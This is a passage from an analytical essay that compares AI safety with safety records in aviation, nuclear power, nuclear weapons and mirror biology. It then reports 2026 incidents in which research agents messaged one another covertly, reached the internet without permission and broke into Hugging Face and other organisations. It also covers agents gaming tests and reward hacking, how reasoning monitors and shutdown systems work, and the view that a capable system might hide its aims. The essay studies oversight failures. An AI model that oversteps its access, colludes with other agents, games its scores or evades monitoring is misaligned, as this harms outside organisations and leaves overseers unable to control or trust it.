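| Tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

When a dam fails, engineers can see what is happening even if they can't stop it. Unexpected things often happen at a university, but if a teacher falls ill, someone else can take the class. A nuclear plant can behave in ways its operators don't expect and leave them no time to work out why. It also needs two incompatible kinds of management, because problems that spread fast require central orders, while unfamiliar problems require people on the spot to use their judgement.

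Perrow decided what to do about each technology by comparing its potential for catastrophe with the cost of doing without it. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted DNA research and some shipping, and tolerated but improved chemical plants, mining and air traffic control. One of the worst industrial disasters in history then came from a technology he had been willing to tolerate. In December 1984, gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his later count.

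Perrow, however, blamed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers, and did not consider them normal accidents. He also accepted that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had become simpler or more loosely coupled. Jet engines, for example, are simpler than the piston engines they replaced. His theory is therefore about particular designs, and a technology that is unmanageable in one design may be manageable in another.

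### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers asked why some organisations do dangerous work for years with so few disasters. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid operators and others, which they called high-reliability organisations. Leaders of these organisations put safety first, trained people constantly, kept backups, learned from near misses and let whoever was closest to a problem act on it. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of the theory, that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

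Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that these organisations did not face the problem Perrow described. Air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes before they do harm. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights in bad weather. The researchers who studied these organisations reported that the staff knew almost everything technical about their work, whereas the space shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved. AI developers are much closer to the shuttle engineers' position, because nobody fully understands how a large neural network produces its answers.

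But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He considered backups the main way to make a system safer, and showed that backups add complexity. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the design or limit the damage. They can limit damage without predicting every accident, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats.

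Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. The armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents, so if good organisation were enough, he should have found few close calls and quick learning from them. Instead, he found many close calls that outsiders had never heard about. In a summary of the research, *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons: backups shared hidden weaknesses, failures spread quickly, and people protected their own part of the organisation instead of learning from mistakes.

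An incident in November 1961 shows how backups can fail together. The air force's bomber headquarters lost contact with the command that would warn it of a Soviet attack, although several supposedly independent telephone and telegraph lines connected them. Bomber crews started their engines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. A bomber already in the air near Thule, Greenland, radioed the warning station there and confirmed that no attack had taken place.

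Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. A defender of high reliability theory could reply that no accident has set off an American nuclear weapon or started a war, and that the bomber near Thule was a backup that worked. The near misses cannot settle which theory is right about the final outcome, but they are stronger evidence against the claim that such organisations reliably learn, since Sagan found that these organisations often failed to learn.

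### Commercial aviation

Aviation has the best record of any dangerous technology for which good figures exist. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra measured the risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight will die on it, including deaths from deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study* gives their 2024 results. The last column of the table applies each rate to the roughly 4.5 billion passengers airlines carried in 2019.

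| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Deaths a year among 4.5 billion passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 12,900 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 6,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 3,500 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1,700 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 570 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 330 |

The risk to each airline passenger has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade, and passengers are now about 39 times safer than in the first period. Total deaths have fallen much less because people fly much more. Airlines carried only about 310 million passengers in 1970, so the old rate would have meant fewer than 900 deaths that year. If use had grown 39-fold, the improvement would only have kept the number of deaths level.

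Barnett attributes the fall to several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of regulators and crash investigators. His figures also show that good aircraft are not enough. In the countries with the weakest records, the risk per boarding in 2018–2022 was 36.5 times that in the leading group, although airlines in both groups fly many of the same models. All these airlines have access to the knowledge that makes flying safe, but using it takes money, trained people and a regulator they cannot ignore.

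Even in the leading countries, regulators can be slow to act. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after faulty software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The model stayed in service until a second crash five months later brought the death toll to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded it, and the American regulator did so for 20 months. Those deaths were avoidable, but the rest of the industry could survive the failure, identify the cause and prevent a third crash of the same kind.

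### Nuclear power

Engineers had to estimate the risk of nuclear power before they had much experience of it. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led by Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. When Three Mile Island's core melted four years later, power reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years by Perrow's count, fewer than 35 of them in reactors as large as Three Mile Island's. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a melted core in 500 reactor-years would have been about 2.5%.

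By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to expect one core-melt accident at Rasmussen's rate. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and they melted five cores. If the true average were one accident, there would still be an 8% chance of three or more, so the record is worse than the estimate but doesn't refute it. The comparison is also rough, because Rasmussen studied American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design.

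The nuclear power industry changed after each accident. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and trained their staff on more realistic simulators. After Chernobyl in 1986, engineers modified the other reactors of that type to make power surges less likely, and operators formed a worldwide association for inspections. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami cut off the electricity that three reactors needed for cooling. Afterward, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, and plants in many countries added portable pumps and generators and reassessed their flood and earthquake risks.

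These reforms may have worked. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, and only one more happened in the next 16,000. But even if the risk had never changed, there would have been about a 10% chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the first fifth of the record. Aviation has had enough accidents to show a clear trend, but nuclear power has had so few that its progress is much harder to measure.

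Estimates made without much experience can be off by far more than Rasmussen's were. Before the loss of Challenger, shuttle managers put the chance of a catastrophe at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers closer to the work put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Perrow cites the sociologist Lee Clarke, who calls official plans "fantasy documents" when they rest on unrealistic assumptions about events nobody has experienced. One example was a plan to evacuate Long Island after a reactor meltdown. A safety case for an AI system far more capable than any before it could also become a fantasy document if its writers had only weaker systems to learn from.

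### Nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 81 years since then, the chance of avoiding one would have been 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 92%, only about twice as high even though the yearly risk is a tenth as large. Even at 3.6% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of avoiding nuclear war.

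A full-scale nuclear war might also have left few people to examine the record, so anyone looking back would probably find no such war even if the risk had been high. This concern applies less to smaller nuclear attacks, which would have left plenty of witnesses. The absence of such attacks since 1945 is some evidence that deterrence and a widely shared reluctance to use the weapons have helped prevent them.

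Near misses provide more information about risk than quiet years do. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. If there had been ten such alarms, each with a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war would have been about 60%. The true figures are unknown, but if no war followed, someone who counted only wars could not tell whether there had been ten alarms or none.

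People have learned from some of these accidents. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after one carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in 1968, contaminating the area. It also credits safety systems with preventing nuclear explosions in several accidents. But a similar crash had scattered plutonium over part of Spain two years before Thule, and the flights had continued. Better locks and sensors can reduce such accidents, but they do much less to stop a leader from deliberately starting a war.

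### Mirror life

Many molecules of life exist in only one of two possible mirror-image forms. A mirror organism would have all of them reversed. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one from existing life by small steps, but that scientists might eventually build a mirror bacterium in a laboratory. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise natural bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. Most antibiotics would fail against it. People might develop new drugs for themselves, but probably not for every plant and animal at risk.

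In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about the danger of mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary by a co-host of a Singapore conference on the subject, several of them had regarded creating such organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. They asked that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary.

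Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in existing life. Scientists who warned against creating them could not recommend learning by trial and error, because the bacteria would reproduce and a single escape might be irreversible. The scientists may be wrong, because a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use and might die out, but some of the most important predictions cannot be confirmed without making one. Holding back would sacrifice little even if the danger is exaggerated, since the likely benefits are small and chemists can produce useful mirror-image molecules without a living organism.

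Institutions have since taken similar positions, though mostly without legal force. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a similar appeal, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a step toward stronger government action. In July 2026 the US government prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a policy published by ASPR (2026), the health department's emergency-preparedness agency. The policy does not ban privately funded work, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance. No binding global prohibition exists, and scientists disagree about how early in the work toward a mirror bacterium a prohibition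 should apply.

Mirror bacteria are not yet a recipe for ruin in Nielsen's sense, because they would be expensive to make today. WHO reports an estimate that the ability to make them is at least a decade away and would require large investments. This gives people time to act before anyone has a product to defend. But AI companies already have products that millions of people use and investors who expect more. The mirror life case shows that experts can call for restraint based on a theoretical argument, even against their own earlier ambitions, but it doesn't show that they could persuade an industry to give up such valuable products.

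### What helped, and how much of it AI has

Aviation had several advantages that the other three technologies partly or wholly lacked. Four cases are too few to prove which of these advantages are necessary, but each advantage plausibly helps people find and correct errors.

| Advantage | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many failures small enough to survive | Yes | Many minor, few severe | Many, often secret | Perhaps none after an escape |
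| Causes that investigators can trace | Usually | Usually, over years | Sometimes | Unknown |
| Time between versions | Years | Decades | Years | None once it spreads |
| No intelligent opponent | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes, but it could evolve |
| Someone able to ground the fleet | Regulators | Regulators | Only each owner | Nobody after an escape |

People use AI millions of times a day, most of its mistakes do little harm, and developers can rerun a failure thousands of times, which crash investigators cannot do. This is the best reason to expect AI to become safer over time, as aviation did. But the worst airliner crash kills several hundred people, so the aviation industry could survive each crash and learn from it. Nobody has established a similar limit on the harm an AI failure could do. If MIRI is right that a capable system would hide its aims until it could succeed, there might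 be no smaller failures to warn of the most important one. People also have to act on the warnings they get. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the same potential for catastrophe but did less harm because conditions such as the wind or the number of people nearby were more favourable.

Investigators can often reconstruct what an AI system did in greater detail than the last minutes of a flight, because a developer can record every input and output, but they have more trouble explaining why the system did it. A metallurgist can find the crack in a turbine blade and tell airlines which other blades to inspect. Researchers can rarely identify the part of a neural network that produced a lie and predict what else it will affect. They may still be able to correct a fault they don't fully understand, as Anthropic did with the version of Claude that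 cheated in training. But when NASA tried this with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, every repair failed. Engineers had known about the problem for two decades when a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

New versions of AI arrive much faster than new aircraft. An airliner can take most of a decade to develop and then fly for over 20 years, whereas OpenAI went from its first model with High cybersecurity capability to its first with Critical capability in about seven months. Optimists can answer that a popular model gets more use in a week than an aircraft gets in years, and that its developer can correct every copy on its servers in a day. Heavy use is enough to find common errors quickly, but it helps less with harm that takes months to appear, such as a company gradually losing the staff who could check the model's work. Investigating a serious plane crash can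 take more than a year. In that time, an AI company may have replaced its model and given the successor more freedom.

Speed also makes coupling tighter. An AI agent that trades shares or reconfigures servers can spread an error before anyone notices, and thousands of companies may depend on the same model, just as the air force's separate telephone lines depended on one relay station. But engineers can add delays, limits and different kinds of backup, as air traffic controllers did by keeping aircraft apart. There is some reason for hope in what happened at the start of 2000, when many computers failed because they could not handle the new date. The failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

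Aviation mostly contends with weather, worn parts and human error, none of which tries to defeat a repair. It has had more difficulty with deliberate attackers. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not break down. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and crashed the aircraft, killing 150 people. AI already has human opponents who look for ways around its safeguards, and a misaligned system could become another. Most of the faults that engineers repair in AI today do not come from deliberate resistance, so ordinary methods may continue to work for some time. Those methods would become less reliable if a system understood the investigation and had a reason to mislead the investigators. The comparison with aircraft is therefore least informative about the systems that most worry Aguirre and MIRI.

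An AI company can shut down a model faster than any regulator has grounded an aircraft, as long as the model runs only on the company's own servers. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. But a company that holds back a model loses the revenue from it, and its rivals can keep offering theirs. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, which is closer to an aviation regulator's power, though the model could keep running elsewhere. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so anyone with a copy and suitable computers could keep running a dangerous one.

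## Whether safety has kept pace with AI capability

Investigators can track aviation safety by counting passengers and deaths, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. They concede that neither side of the gap has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate its size. They add that a growing gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate, because the safeguards may have started out stronger than necessary. A gap that stays the same may also have been unsafe from the start.

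The available evidence is test scores for successive models and, since the summer of 2026, a record of serious incidents, but the two don't always agree.

### Test scores from one model to the next

Most of the safety scores that developers report for their own models have improved. Anthropic's audit results improved in 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better in the company's tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those tests, Astra ignored tempting targets that Sol often attacked.

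The UK AI Security Institute reported the opposite result on 28 September, from a different test of the same two models. It switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity filters and let a pre-release version of Astra work in a simulated network. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. But completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to try. If Sol tried just as often and usually failed, Astra would be better at attacking but no less obedient. It would still be more dangerous, so a developer falls behind on safety if a model's skill grows while its tendency to misbehave stays the same.

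The instructions and software a model runs with can affect safety more than the choice of model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model breaks into the surrounding computer systems when it is supposed to be solving a task. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. By comparison, the share of harmful requests that got past the model's refusals fell less than fivefold between the models Sol and Astra. A company can therefore make a product much safer without first fixing the model, which should reassure customers. But the result is worrying for laboratories, where researchers often remove those protections to see what a model can do.

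According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report from Greece, OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Monitoring depends heavily on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI explains that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. Even a small decline in monitoring could be dangerous, because a monitor that catches 98% of dangerous actions misses twice as many as one that catches 99%.

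Capability is nearly as hard to measure as control. OpenAI proposes measuring capability with perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of a text) and other tests. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that come from reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

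### AI researchers and ten known faults

Safety research might keep up if AI could do much of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested this on ten faults that researchers already know how to measure. These included deception, making up facts, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a test instead of doing what the user wants.

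For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. They read the literature, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. They could read one another's results, and continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped making progress. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

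They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the share of the gap closed on each using a geometric mean, so an agent gained little by solving one test and neglecting the rest. If a method closed 50% of the gap on two tests and 2% on two others, the ordinary average would be 26%, but the geometric mean would be 10%.

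The agents reduced all ten faults. For every fault, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods that worked on the small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually worked in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests.

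Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

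The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, whereas the researchers got one attempt each. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The comparison strongly suggests that AI can search through known kinds of solution cheaply, but it does little to show that AI has better ideas than people. Most of the agents' ideas were conventional. For the fault of agreeing with the user, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach.

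A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the test or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these were among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. But Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement about which agents had cheated, and the agents were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% would leave out any cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

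A smaller experiment came closer to what the companies hope to do. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released version's 72% after Anthropic's full training. However, Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

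The approach depends on a test that measures improvement, so agents can't work on a fault that nobody has noticed, or one so rare that tests seldom provoke it. Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow when a fault appears only after days of work. Five agents can run 150 half-hour experiments in 15 hours, but if each experiment took three days, they would need 90 days, and capability research could advance faster than safety research. The study therefore supports the hope that safety can keep pace on familiar faults, but the fault that OpenAI's agents had developed was unfamiliar.

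### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal service, and some found a way to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
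| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and one OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' heavy use causes an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain their message board and internet access the same day |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public without knowing who was responsible |
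| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face announced the attack three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already notified law enforcement. By then the agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

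The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to attack a program and retrieve a hidden answer. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up, and searched other companies' computers for solutions. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

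Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They had read about the test online and concluded that they also needed to show they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they found it, so days of attacks gained them nothing.

The agents in the attack divided up the work, got in one another's way and argued about what was permissible, so the attack had little in common with a single machine carrying out a secret plan. Some agents left, including one whose reasoning said "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until a third posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent took this as permission and went ahead.

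Much of this was visible in the agents' written reasoning, but nobody was monitoring the test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate after using what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring methods, so the monitors might do worse against new kinds of behaviour.

People also failed to act on what they did see. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The team that noticed the agents in May saw two of the main elements of the attack, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know how important those elements were. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, fixed it and restarted the tests. Sagan found the same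 weakness in the handling of American nuclear weapons.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has also separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, and clarified who can stop a run. New training exercises reward models for saying that a task is impossible, or for ignoring instructions from agents with no authority to give them. These measures address the faults the investigation found, and the September incident gave an early indication of how well they worked.

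### September and the other breaches

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This happened two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and despite a great deal of work to prevent the same broad kind of failure that had occurred in May. But this time OpenAI's monitor detected it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. OpenAI had disclosed the incident by 25 September, whereas it had taken 70 days to disclose the agents' activity that began in May.

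In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut off any research job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that software checks with a central service whenever a job asks a model for more output. Once someone decides to stop the job, the service refuses the request, and the output ends within 35 seconds. If the service breaks down, every job stops.

Control Room can stop a job, but somebody or something must first notice that it needs stopping. Staff still have up to 30 minutes to check a serious alert. The agent that hesitated at Hugging Face got its answer within a six-minute deadline, so a similar group could make five such decisions in 30 minutes. OpenAI wants to automate shutdowns for severe cases, which would remove much of this delay. Control Room also can't undo anything an agent has already done on somebody else's computer.

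Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, so the earliest breach stayed out of public view for about three months or more. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions agents that obtained a research organisation's private data and one case in which agents altered an outside database.

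In another incident, an OpenAI agent got past the controls on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the files contained no patient records. The harm seems to have been small, but the site had nothing to do with AI research, and its operators had no particular reason to expect an attack from an AI lab's agents.

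After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, and the number depends on what counts as an incident, but it would be hard to describe the July attack as an isolated mistake.

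### Pauses in training

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided separately for each kind of work whether that work could safely restart. In August the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

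The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The next known escape to the internet came 23 days later, and OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the company's November safety statement, says this halt lasted 11 days. That is consistent with other reports, which date the escape to 20 September and the restart to 1 October, though NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September.

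OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its new offline training environment. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between separate tasks among the findings. Even the strengthened system therefore had versions of the same weaknesses as the one that failed in July. It was much better to find them in a drill, but the drill could not reveal flaws that those agents were unable to find.

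The agents also discovered a flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version. Users remained exposed for about eight months after the fix was written. A fix protects people only once it is installed on the systems they use, and many of those systems belong to organisations that will never read an AI company's report.

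On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a trial review earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI was also holding back a finished model. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1 Astra would probably be late. In mid-November OpenAI was still citing it as a model it had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The delay probably cost the company sales, so it is better evidence of commitment than a promise would be.

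Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down. But Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, so by its account the delay was not a case of learning from failure.

OpenAI's two halts lasted about 25 days in total, whereas its models took seven months to go from High to Critical cybersecurity capability. A pause of that length is enough to repair known weaknesses in a computer network, but much too short to solve research problems like how to supervise work that people can't easily score, which held up Leike's team for much of 2025.

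### Whether the fixes are catching up

People who trust the engineering approach can find considerable support in this record. The incidents did limited damage, and each one stopped within days or weeks of somebody recognising it. OpenAI published an unusually frank account, let outsiders investigate and accepted substantial expense. Fortune (2026) reports estimates that the computing needed to investigate the attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. Most importantly, the company seems to have become faster at noticing trouble. In July it took eight days after the break-in to raise an alarm, but in September its monitor caught a model before anyone reported an attack on another organisation.

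On a pessimistic reading, safety has not kept pace, because ten years of research have not removed reward hacking and greater capability has made it dangerous. OpenAI's early example is a program from about a decade ago that learned to go round in circles in a boat-racing game, collecting the same targets, because this earned more points than finishing the race. In 2026, agents with the same basic fault attacked another company. OpenAI also found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents communicated without permission and probed forbidden systems more and more often. Some of that probing had earned rewards, so training may have been teaching the behaviour that engineers were trying to prevent.

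The number of known incidents can't settle which reading is right. Suppose a company has ten breaches in one year and notices 20% of them, so it reports two. The next year it has only five but notices 80%, so it reports four. Its record looks twice as bad even though its safety has improved. OpenAI's review of past activity must have had some effect like this, because the company was looking for incidents it had missed.

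Delays in disclosure distort the figures in the other direction. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from the first action to disclosure as 70 days. Manifold's list ran to 30 October, so if the usual delay applied, an incident that began after 21 August had less than an even chance of appearing on it. The true delay must be longer, since the median excludes incidents that nobody has disclosed. A fall in the latest months of the list would therefore be very weak evidence that incidents were becoming less frequent.

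Most disclosures also give too little detail to show whether newer models are safer. Only 12% of those on Manifold's list, or about seven, gave the exact model and version involved, and fewer than a quarter fully explained the cause. Outside evaluators may improve this. Under agreements announced in November, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Until they report, almost all the detailed evidence about OpenAI's improvement since July comes from OpenAI.

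How serious the incidents were depends partly on the definition of loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the term only when AI systems are outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The July attack doesn't meet this definition, because OpenAI could still switch off its agents once it knew what they were doing. But it resembles what he calls an accidental loss of control, in which agents interact or coordinate in ways that nobody planned. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases, and Control Room is one. If a system deliberately worked against its overseers, he thinks they would need measures they could escalate, because the system would adapt to a fixed one.

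None of the incidents tested defences of that second kind. The agents in July wrote down what they were doing, often plainly, and the model in September did not get past the monitor. OpenAI's improvements are therefore evidence about systems whose misbehaviour shows in what they write, but much weaker evidence about the systems MIRI fears, especially if written reasoning becomes less informative as models become more capable.

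The improvements also protect only OpenAI's own computers. The company expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI may favour people who protect computer systems. If other developers repeat OpenAI's mistakes with equally capable models, the world could have more attacks even while OpenAI has fewer. So far the record supports the claim that one company has learned to detect a particular kind of failure faster, but not that such failures are becoming rarer or less serious. The record also includes only failures that somebody noticed.

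## What extra time buys, and whether it can be had

OpenAI's training halts in 2026 lasted weeks, but people who want to slow AI down, such as MIRI's researchers, usually want delays of years. Extra time lowers the risk from AI only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer or to prepare society for it, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime.

The benefit of a delay also depends on what companies stop doing. If they stop training new models but keep selling the old ones, researchers cannot study stronger systems, while hospitals and businesses come to depend more on the current ones. If companies instead train a new model but keep it from customers, researchers can study it before anyone depends on it, as long as the model is safe to study.

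### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but know too little about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Some scientists warned about the lead almost at once but could not yet show how much harm exhaust fumes would do. By the time others could, millions of cars ran on leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

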